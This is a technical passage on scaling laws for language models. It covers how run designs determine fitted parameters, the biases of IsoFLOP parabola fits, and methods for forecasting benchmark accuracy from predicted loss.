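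κ + 2 + 1/κ = (1 + q)²/V.

The condition number κ therefore stays below a chosen target if V is at least τ = (1 + q)²/κ_target.

With β = 0.28 and a target of 100, the ratios 20 and 400 give x values of 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance V is the square of half their difference, 0.0151. The average of x² is 0.111, so the threshold τ is 1.111²/100 = 0.0123. The design passes, with V/τ = 1.22. For the ratios 20 and 100, x is 0.432 and 0.275, the variance is 0.0061 and the threshold is 0.0128. This design fails, with V/τ = 0.48. If the lower ratio is 20, the higher one must be at least 268 for the design to pass.

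Intermediate ratios reduce the variance. If a third of the runs move to a ratio of 90, the variance of the design with ratios of 20 and 400 drops from 1.22 to 0.84, and the design fails. Kricheli and colleagues therefore recommend two ratios, with half of the runs at each and the model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This makes for a weaker check of the formula, because two runs at each model size show how much the loss falls with more data, but not whether it falls as a power law.

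### What the test leaves out

The test is accurate only to leading order because it treats N^(α−β) as 1. With an exponent gap of 0.06, this factor is about 2.6 for a model with 10 million parameters. Kricheli and colleagues calculated κ exactly for the ten model sizes in their experiments and got 27 for the ratios 20 and 400. For 20 and 100 they got 80, which meets the target even though the design fails the test. The ratios 1 and 5 pass the test but have an exact κ of 148. Across 432 two-ratio designs, the exact κ was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the leading-order value. They therefore use the test as a first screen and base the final decision on the exact κ.

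Even the exact κ depends on the units of the parameters. Multiplying every D by 20 changes the ratios 1 and 5 to 20 and 100, but only rescales the column for B. With the same model sizes and noise, both designs therefore determine A equally precisely. Yet one passes the test and the other fails, and using the exact κ reverses both results. Rewriting the Chinchilla law in terms of Droppo and Elibol's coefficients, which changes no predicted loss, raises κ for the ratios 20 and 400 from 27 to 27,186.

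The correlation between the columns does not have this problem. The table gives this correlation for designs with two ratios and β = 0.28, assuming equal exponents. The last column shows how much the correlation inflates the standard error of A if the other three parameters are known.

| Higher ratio divided by lower | Correlation of the columns | Standard error of A, relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|
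| 2 | 0.995 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.930 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.801 | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first factor of 20, and there is no threshold that separates good designs from bad ones. Runs at 1 and 20 tokens per parameter determine A as well as runs at 20 and 400 do, with one twentieth of the compute. However, the lower ratios are safe to use only if the formula holds at 1 token per parameter. In the Chinchilla runs, it seemed to break down below 0.4.

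The test also assumes that every ratio includes the same model sizes. Otherwise, even many ratios may not help. At the compute-optimal size, α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β), so the columns for A and B are exactly proportional across compute-optimal models. If the exponents differ, these models all have different ratios of tokens to parameters, but the runs still cannot separate A from B, even when the exponents are known. Kricheli and colleagues prove this for any design in which D grows as N^(α/β).

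The test covers only the two scale coefficients, not their trade-offs with the exponents and the loss floor. The ratios 20 and 400 pass the test, but κ for all five parameters is still many orders of magnitude above 100.

### An audit of published designs

Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to published work, starting from the papers in Li and colleagues' survey. Of 206 candidate papers, 24 fitted a law in both N and D and reported enough detail to recover the trained ratios. With a target of 100, 11 designs pass and 13 fail, including three that used a single ratio. The table shows six of these designs.

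| Design | Number of ratios | Range of ratios | V/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 95 | 0.09 to 42,600 | 5.76 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 151 | 0.04 to 341 | 5.55 |
| Choshen and colleagues | 243 | 0.87 to 4,284 | 3.74 |
| OLMo ladder | 4 | 20 to 200 | 0.47 |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 10 to 60 | 0.30 |
| DataDecide | 1 | 100 | 0 |

A design that misses the target usually loses only a moderate amount of precision. The OLMo ladder's 0.47 corresponds to a κ of about 210, compared with the threshold of 100. The standard error of the poorly determined combination of A and B grows roughly with the square root of κ, so it is about 1.5 times as large as at the threshold. Most of the failing designs miss the target by less than a factor of four, which at most doubles that standard error, and four times as many runs would compensate. Kricheli and colleagues therefore interpret most failures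 as a weakly determined split between size and data, not as a useless fit. Predictions near the trained ratios hardly depend on that split. If a design has only a single ratio and the exponents are equal, however, no number of additional runs on the same ray would help.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee much either. The Chinchilla runs pass easily, but in the replication's main refit the standard error of B was 62% of the estimate. The proof behind the test also covers only collinear designs, and all six of those in the audit fail. The 11 designs that pass are not collinear, so the threshold is only a heuristic for them.

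Some evidence suggests that the test predicts which designs forecast better. In the comparisons on published losses, when only the non-collinear subset met the threshold, it gave the better forecast 53% to 76% of the time. These cases mostly involved targets of 10,000 or more, far looser than the audit's target of 100.

### Optimal experimental design

A more general method from statistics is D-optimal design, which chooses the set of runs that maximizes the determinant of JᵀJ. This minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible parameters, which is proportional to one divided by the square root of the determinant. Changing the units of a parameter multiplies the determinant of every design by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. For A and B in the ratio-spread test, the determinant is proportional to V, so D-optimality also favours widely separated ratios, but without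 a threshold.

The criterion also applies to the trade-off between the exponent and the floor. For the earlier row of ten models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, with noise of 0.005 nats, even spacing on a logarithmic scale gives the exponent a standard error of 0.037. The D-optimal design puts a third of the runs at each of 100 million, 273 million and 1 billion parameters. With the same number of runs, it lowers the standard error to 0.028 but uses about 12% more compute.

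The calculation requires approximate values for all the parameters. Kricheli and colleagues consider this a drawback of optimal design, since their own test needs only one exponent. The drawback is small in this example, because raising the assumed α from 0.34 to 0.50 lowers the middle size only from 273 million to 255 million.

A more serious weakness is that D-optimality assumes the formula is correct. A curve with three parameters can pass through the average losses at three sizes whatever the true shape is, so the design cannot reveal a misfit. In the experiments with small models, the formula's error seemed to matter more than noise. A few runs at other sizes are therefore worth the loss of some precision.

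D-optimality also treats all parameters as equally important. If the aim is a single forecast, researchers can instead minimize its variance, σ²·gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g, for a fixed compute budget. They can also choose runs in stages, as Lee and colleagues did when they used each forecast's uncertainty to select the next point on a scaling curve. Kricheli and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which researchers estimate β from a first batch of runs and add a more distant ratio if the updated test fails.

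### IsoFLOP slices and parabolas

IsoFLOP slices already cover a wide range of ratios of tokens to parameters (k). At fixed compute, k is proportional to 1/N², so models between one eighth and eight times the optimal size have ratios that span a factor of 4,096. However, many researchers use the Chinchilla paper's second method, which fits a parabola to each slice and a power law to the lowest points, instead of fitting the Chinchilla law to the runs. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have all used this method.

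The method avoids estimating A and B, but introduces a bias, because the true slice isn't a parabola. Let w be ln(N/N*), the distance from the optimal size, and let P and Q be the size and data terms at the optimum. Along the slice,

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw), with αP = βQ.

The cubic term of this curve is proportional to β² − α², so it vanishes only if the exponents are equal. If α is larger, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones, which shifts the parabola's minimum towards larger models. The shift is the same at every compute budget because P and Q shrink in proportion. Every recommended model size is therefore off by the same factor, but the allocation exponent is still correct.

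Czech and colleagues measured this bias with noise-free losses calculated from known laws. They centred each slice exactly on the optimum, used budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs for the fit, and extrapolated to 10²⁴. The table gives the error in the recommended number of tokens, as reported in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Open Athena's web version of the study.

| Sizes in each slice, relative to the optimum | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
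|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 | −5.1% | −23.1% |

With Hoffmann's exponents, the error is small compared with the other uncertainties of an extrapolation over three orders of magnitude. It becomes important when α and β differ greatly. In published fits for two multimodal models, for example, β is 1.6 and 1.9 times α.

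Slices that miss the optimum cause a second bias, even with equal exponents. When Open Athena centred each slice on three times the optimal number of tokens, with sizes between one eighth and eight times the centre, the extrapolated recommendation was 2.6% too high. Narrowing the slices increases this error but reduces the one caused by the asymmetry. If the centre drifts relative to the optimum as the budget grows, the allocation exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. In simulations that combined this drift with the very unequal exponents, the recommended number of tokens was off by up to 35%.

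The disagreement can be larger on real data. Czech and colleagues digitized the runs behind Llama 3 and extrapolated to the budget of its 405-billion-parameter model. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a joint fit of the Chinchilla law did. If the joint fit is right, training with the higher count would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The waste is modest because the loss curve is flat near the optimum.

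Because the true optimum is unknown, the 6.5% measures a disagreement between two fits to the same runs. The simulated biases are too small to explain it. Slices with a threefold drift, simulated from the fitted Llama 3 law, gave only 0.2%. But the two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed the runs that made slices lopsided and the slices with too little curvature to locate a minimum. This suggests that the quality of the slices matters more than the choice between a parabola and the full law.

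Fitting a separate parabola to each compute budget also uses the runs inefficiently. With equal exponents and perfectly centred slices, where the method has no bias, its estimate of the allocation exponent had about eight times the variance of the estimate from a joint fit. The joint fit estimates one set of parameters from all the budgets, whereas each parabola has three parameters of its own.

### Variable projection

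As a replacement, Czech and colleagues propose a joint fit that searches only over α and β and finds E, A and B by least squares. A grid of 32 × 32 exponent pairs supplies a starting point, and a local optimizer refines it. They call the method VPNLS, for variable projection with non-negative least squares, and its basic version does not allow negative values of E, A or B.

In one noise-free example with the very unequal exponents, the condition number of the search fell from 3.5 × 10¹¹ for five parameters to 11 for two. This makes the minimum much easier to find, but it does not make A and B more certain, because both searches minimize the same error over the same runs and so give estimates with the same covariance. Czech and colleagues describe A and B as effectively undetermined even by perfect data, but their method recovered all five parameters from such data almost exactly. The five-parameter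 condition number is so large partly because of the parameters' units, as well as the trade-offs between them.

They then compared methods on 9,216 noisy simulations, some with only four runs per slice. The largest error in the allocation exponent was 716% for the parabola fits, 44% for the standard procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 34% for VPNLS. The last two had similar typical errors, so a carefully run standard fit gives up little accuracy.

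VPNLS assumes that the Chinchilla law is correct and that the noise is equally large for every run. It minimizes squared errors, so researchers have to deal with outliers beforehand. On 217 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, it gave a β of 0.459, while a fit with the Huber loss gave 0.408. The replication's main refit, which left out five outliers, gave 0.366. The estimate of β therefore depends on the choice of runs and error measure, even when the optimizer finds the exact minimum.

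### Exponents fixed by theory

Theory could supply the exponents instead of the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all share the same exponents, and that text and architecture change only the coefficients. They derive this from three mechanisms:

- As a model's predictions become more confident, the softmax function that turns its outputs into probabilities makes the gradients fade. The excess loss then falls as the cube root of training time, and hence of the amount of data.
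- A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, which gives a loss inversely proportional to depth.

The number of parameters is about 12 times the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). The law becomes

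L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3).

Its three remaining parameters enter linearly, so ordinary least squares can fit them. In the row of ten models, knowing the exponent reduces the standard error of the constant term, which combines the floor and the data term, from 0.06 to 0.007 nats. The choice of runs still matters, because with equal exponents, runs on a single ray cannot separate A from B. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)³, so a 10% error in B/A changes it by about a third.

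This precision depends on the theory being right. In the same row of ten models, an error of 0.01 in the assumed exponent shifts the constant term by 0.016 nats, more than twice its new standard error. A confidence interval calculated with a fixed exponent does not account for this shift.

Liu and Gore show that the fixed exponents fit losses from the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well. A good fit is weak evidence, because exponents from 0.28 to 0.42 can reproduce nearly the same losses if the floor also changes. When they let the exponent for training time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. The replication's exponents for the Chinchilla runs, 0.348 and 0.366 with standard errors of 0.02, are also compatible with one third. These results make the hypothesis plausible for text but don't establish it to within 0.01.

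Other theories attribute the exponents to the statistics of the data. One of them predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for language, which Liu and Gore say agrees with early training. They suggest that the theories may describe different stages of training, with the one-third law applying once predictions become confident. The unequal exponents of the multimodal fits are harder to reconcile with a universal value, unless those fits are distorted. Liu and Gore present their proposal as a hypothesis that needs further verification. A cautious researcher could fit the law once with free exponents and once with fixed ones, and report how much the forecasts differ.

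### Reporting only the combined coefficient

If all the runs have the same ratio and the budget allows no more, Kricheli and colleagues recommend reporting the reduced law L = E + ψ·N^(−α), where ψ combines A and B. Three model sizes are enough to identify its three parameters, and the precision of the estimates does not depend on the exponent gap. The usual trade-off between the exponent α and the floor E remains.

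The reduced law assumes equal exponents, but this causes very little error along the trained ray. With Hoffmann's values and 20 tokens per parameter, a reduced law that matches the losses at 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion parameters has an exponent of 0.31. It overpredicts the loss by 0.001 nats at 10 billion parameters and by 0.003 nats at 100 billion. These errors are smaller than the noise in most experiments.

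This option needs no extra runs, but the reduced law cannot predict the loss at another ratio or give a compute-optimal size.

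## From uncertain loss curves to capability forecasts

Even a well-identified scaling law predicts only the loss. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run usually wants to know how the model will score on tests of programming, mathematics or science. Forecasting those scores often takes two steps, first predicting the loss from N and D and then predicting the score from the loss. In the second step, an error in the predicted loss can have almost no effect on the predicted accuracy or can change it by several percentage points.

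### The variance of a predicted loss

Whether the covariance matrix Σ of the fitted parameters comes from the Jacobian or from bootstrap refits, the first-order variance of a predicted loss is again

Var(L̂) ≈ gᵀΣg,

where g holds the derivatives of the prediction. For the Chinchilla law with parameters (E, A, B, α, β), they are

g = (1, N^(−α), D^(−β), −A·N^(−α)·ln N, −B·D^(−β)·ln D).

The table shows the standard error of the predicted loss at three model sizes, with and without the correlations between the three fitted parameters. These errors are for the earlier row of ten models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, with noise of 0.005 nats.

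| Model size (parameters) | Standard error with correlations (nats) | Standard error without correlations (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| 10 billion | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| 100 billion | 0.034 | 0.061 |

Ignoring the correlations makes the forecast for 10 billion parameters look three times as uncertain as it is. It also hides how the uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

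Forecasts would become less certain further from the training runs even if the floor were known. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty in the exponent α adds forecast uncertainty that grows with the logarithmic distance from those runs. For a model 100 times larger than the centre of the data, a standard error of 0.02 in α makes the size term uncertain by about 0.02 × ln 100, or 9%.

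The formula assumes the law is correct. Zhao and Ren fitted a power law without a floor to five small models, and it underpredicted the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor also improved their predictions for LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage. The average error fell from 22.0% to 5.9% for models trained on the standard text, and from 22.1% to 10.2% for models trained on a version without duplicates.

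The formula is also local, so it can miss distant fits that are almost as good, such as those behind the 14-fold to 146-fold compute ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. It is safer to pass every near-optimal fit or bootstrap refit through both steps and report the full range of final scores. The full range matters most for a run at a new ratio of tokens to parameters, where the errors in A and B no longer cancel.

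### From loss to accuracy

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test usually stays between the level of guessing and some maximum, so researchers often relate it to the loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

y = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀))).

Here y₀ is the accuracy of guessing, H the largest possible gain above it, L₀ the loss at which a model has achieved half of that gain, and s the steepness. If q is the fraction of the gain achieved so far, the slope of the curve has size s·H·q(1 − q), and

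standard error of y ≈ s·H·q(1 − q) × standard error of L.

The slope is greatest at L₀, where it equals sH/4, and falls towards zero on both plateaus. Suppose guessing gives 25%, the maximum is 95%, L₀ is 2.0 nats and s is 10 per nat. The next table applies the standard error of 0.02 nats from the 10-billion-parameter forecast to five predicted losses.

| Predicted loss (nats) | Predicted accuracy | Standard error (percentage points) | Accuracy range for ±2 standard errors in loss |
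|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 26.3% | 0.2 | 25.8% to 26.9% |
| 2.2 | 33.3% | 1.5 | 30.8% to 36.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 3.5 | 53.1% to 66.9% |
| 1.8 | 86.7% | 1.5 | 83.2% to 89.2% |
| 1.6 | 93.7% | 0.2 | 93.1% to 94.2% |

The same error in loss has 14 times as much effect in the middle of the curve as near its ends.

These figures treat the sigmoid as known, but researchers have to fit it too. If all the small models are on the lower plateau, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the accuracy is approximately

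y₀ + H·e^(sL₀)·e^(−sL).

The scores then determine the product H·e^(sL₀) but not H and L₀ separately, much as runs on one ray determine only the sum ψ when the exponents are equal. A second sigmoid with a maximum of 60% and an L₀ of 2.07 differs from the example's by less than 0.2 percentage points at any loss above 2.3 nats. At a loss of 1.6 nats, the second sigmoid predicts an accuracy of 60%, while the example's predicts 94%.

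If the errors of the two steps are independent, the total variance of a measured score is

Var(y) ≈ (dy/dL)²·gᵀΣg + hᵀΩh + v,

where h holds the derivatives of y with respect to the sigmoid's parameters, Ω is their covariance matrix and v is the sampling variance of the test. A test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%. Most of the remaining error may come from Ω, which a perfect loss forecast would not reduce.

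### The OLMo ladder and DataDecide

The OLMo ladder is a set of small models used to predict the benchmark accuracy of two larger target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions use the two-step method, but with a task loss, measured on the correct answers to each benchmark, in place of the general loss. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the targets. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. On four other tasks, many of which had noisier scores, the average error was 6.9 points.

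An error of 2 points is small for planning a model, but may be too large for choosing between two nearly equal training datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts by the decisions they lead to. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, three random seeds for each combination, and 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether results from small models predicted which one would give the higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

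Simply comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This comparison needs about 2% of the target's compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. None of the eight scaling-law variants gave better decisions for the same compute. The default variant fitted a power law with a floor to the losses for each text, then used a sigmoid to convert the predicted loss to accuracy.

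Kricheli and colleagues mention this result among their examples of fits at a single ratio. But the small and large models in DataDecide share that ratio, so the forecast stays at the ratio used for fitting and does not require separating A from B. The noise that extrapolation adds to each forecast is a more plausible explanation for the result.

Suppose one text is truly 2 points better than another at the target size, and each extrapolated score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The forecasts then pick the better text only about 68% of the time. If the small models differ by 1.5 points and each score has a standard error of 1 point, comparing the small models directly picks the better text about 86% of the time, provided the ranking of the texts stays the same as models grow.

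Some pairs are too close for any method to rank reliably. For some texts, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at 1 billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs each has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Predictability also varied greatly by task. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 1/100,000 of the target's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions became better than trivial only at intermediate checkpoints of the target runs. At small scales, it often helped to score the probability of the correct answer instead of whether the model ranked it first. The probability can improve while accuracy is still on its lower plateau. With 0.01% of the target's compute, probability scoring made more than 80% of decisions correct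 on several benchmarks, including two programming tests on which small models rarely produce a correct answer.

### Benchmarks that do not follow the loss

A two-step forecast assumes that scores depend on the loss in a simple way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues studied. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth improvement that was roughly linear in a transformed loss. On the other 28, accuracy changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

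Tasks outside the 39% may still be possible to forecast. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is difficult to extrapolate, but a sigmoid might describe it well once some models are on the steep part. Whether a trend appears can also depend on the choice of models. BoolQ accuracy showed no trend in the DataDecide models, which covered a narrow range of losses, but did in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range.

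Details of the test also matter. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose smoothly in the DataDecide models but changed direction in the models of Gadre and colleagues, whose version offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues present this task as one of three, out of ten shared by the two projects, on which the trends differed.

The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, switching between these two measures reversed which training text appeared better. A precise loss forecast is of little use if the loss is measured on text unrelated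 to the test.

### Predicting solutions to mathematics problems

Most of these benchmarks ask a model to choose among given answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) instead studied mathematics problems that require a written solution. Each model made several attempts at each problem, and the pass rate p was the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems. The tests used 128 school problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. The study tested Pythia models in eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens.

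They compared three ways of predicting −ln p:

- from training compute, with the law E₀ + C₀/C^γ;
- from N and D, with a law of the Chinchilla form;
- from the average probability G that the model gives to reference solutions, with the law ξ + K·(−ln G)^κ.

To test each law, the researchers fitted it to lower-compute checkpoints and predicted the pass rate of the highest-compute one, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOPs. They then gradually raised the compute limit on the fitted checkpoints. The table shows how many powers of ten below the target's compute this limit could be before the fitted parameters changed substantially. The MATH figures cover only the exponents.

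| Predictor | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| N and D | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 for the size exponent, 1 for the data exponent |
| Reference solutions | about 5 | 2 |

The law in N and D fitted the observed GSM8K results more closely than the compute law, but did not predict the largest model's performance much better. One would expect this if its extra parameters are poorly determined. All three laws had broadly similar errors.

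With either one or 100 attempts per problem, the compute law's error in −ln p levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of this size gives a prediction of 3.7% or 6.7%. If the true pass rate is 50%, it gives 47% or 54%.

The reference-solution law looks exceptionally stable on GSM8K, but the MATH result does not support a general advantage. The law also requires the large model's own probabilities as input. To use it before training the large model, a developer would have to predict these probabilities, for example from compute, which would reintroduce the uncertainty of an ordinary scaling law.

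The estimated floors show that a single fitted parameter may have little meaning. In theory, the compute law describes the best division of compute between N and D, so it should have the same floor as the law in N and D. But for the fewest attempts on GSM8K, the fitted floors were about 2 and 3.87. If the logarithms are natural, these floors imply that unlimited pre-training would raise the pass rate to at most 14% under one law and 2% under the other. Neither figure is a credible limit for language models in general.

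### Newer ways to forecast scores

Small models often fail every problem on a hard test, so their scores contain almost no information about larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints of varying strength. Accuracy rises smoothly with hint strength, even for models that score near zero without hints. Fitting accuracy as a function of both model scale and hint strength then predicts the largest model's score without hints. The prediction's median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard law fitted only to scores without hints.

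The hints move weak models onto the steep part of the curve, where their scores provide more information about the sigmoid. The forecast still depends on the assumption that hints and scale have related effects across the whole range. A hint that supplies a missing fact, for example, may not have the same effect as a larger model's better reasoning.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law directly from compute to accuracy, without using the loss. The fit used runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, excluding those less than 5 points above chance. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute, the average error was below 3 points. A broken power law did almost as well. The result is encouraging for short extrapolations, but it does not test how to choose between formulas when extrapolating compute by a factor of 100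 or more.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the rest of an accuracy curve from its observed part and the losses on individual tokens. The token losses keep information that an average loss discards, but the method needs some observations of the model's accuracy before it can make a forecast.

Many earlier laws were also untested on the hardest kinds of problems, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026). A law's success on school science questions is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast advanced research ability.

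### Forecasts published before the run

A forecast published before a run finishes is stronger evidence than a test on old results, because the forecaster can't adjust the formula or the selection of runs to suit the outcome. Marin preregistered a loss forecast for its largest Delphi model, and the error was below 0.2%. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the same process also forecasts performance on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the math test GSM8K, and the programming test HumanEval.

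Marin first predicts a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, then converts it into accuracy using a sigmoid fitted to other models. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, accuracies stay near chance while the probabilities continue to improve. The model card reports an error of 0.2% for the loss forecast but none for the benchmark forecasts, so this figure supports only the first step.

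A second Marin forecast concerned a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before training and that the actual loss was lower. The lower loss is good for the developer, but it is still a forecasting error.

*Predict before you train* (2026) provides evidence from particle physics. It fits a law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per run, and tests it on five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error in the predicted loss was 0.26%, and the largest was 0.66%. For a language model with a loss of 2 nats, a 0.66% error would be 0.013 nats, enough to shift the accuracy in the earlier sigmoid example by 2.3 percentage points where the curve is steepest.

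### Capability boundaries from released models

Outside researchers rarely have a set of small models that match a developer's large one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares thousands of released models from many developers. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the accuracy that only 2% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should exceed. It fits this capability boundary as a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute.

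The models had gone through post-training, which is further training to improve instruction following, reasoning and other behaviour. With 10²⁴ FLOPs of pre-training compute, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. That margin is large relative to the target, since a share of 4% would be twice as many exceptional models as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks and three pairs of periods, the calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a boundary that ignores compute.

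On the hardest MATH problems, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than it was meant to allow, so models could now achieve better results with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues limited each test to amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so their study provides evidence about changes over time but does not test extrapolation to larger models.

### Inputs that N and D leave out

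N and D describe pre-training, but many capabilities depend heavily on post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A forecast based on pre-training is therefore more complete for factual knowledge than for reasoning.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, adds its own compute budget. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training recipe that gave long, log-linear improvements in performance, meaning roughly equal gains each time the amount of training doubled. A forecaster cannot determine the size of those gains, or where they stop, from runs that vary only N and D. That requires separate experiments that vary the amount of reinforcement learning, ideally on more than one base model.

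Capability forecasts also depend on compute used after training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that as the number of attempts per GSM8K problem rose to 10,000, the fitted compute exponent increased from 0.12 to 0.38 and the floor fell to zero. A forecast of the pass rate therefore has to specify how many attempts the model may make. A law fitted to repeated sampling may not apply to a model that uses more compute on a single answer.

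Changes in training data can alter both steps of a forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same pre-training loss and the same pre-training data have similar capabilities, even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. When the data differ, models with equal losses may score differently. The loss curve may carry over better. Choshen and colleagues found that a scaling law fitted to one model family, together with a single model from another, can sometimes predict losses in the second family accurately.

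Outsiders do not know N or D for many leading models. Schaeffer and colleagues used only Pythia partly because other families did not disclose each model's token count or release enough intermediate checkpoints. An estimate of total compute only partly makes up for this, because loss also depends on how the compute is split between N and D. With Hoffmann's exponents, a model one tenth of the compute-optimal size, trained on ten times the optimal amount of data, reaches a loss that an optimal run would reach with about a fifth of the compute.

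Even a published size is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. The model in Marin's second forecast has 129 billion parameters in total but uses only 16 billion for each token. With an exponent of 0.34 and a fixed coefficient, using the total instead of the active parameter count would halve the size term. A law fitted to ordinary models does not determine which count to use.

Forecasts from time trends do not require N, D or the split between them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The trend in this horizon reflects larger models, better data and improved post-training together, but its estimated rate depends on the period used for the fit. In METR's January 2026 table, published with *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time was 89 days for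 data since 2024 and about 196 days for the full series since 2019. The table lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, which after one more year would grow to about 91 hours at the first rate and 19 hours at the second. A correction in March 2026 reduced recent models' values by up to 20%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so neither forecast can be checked with them.
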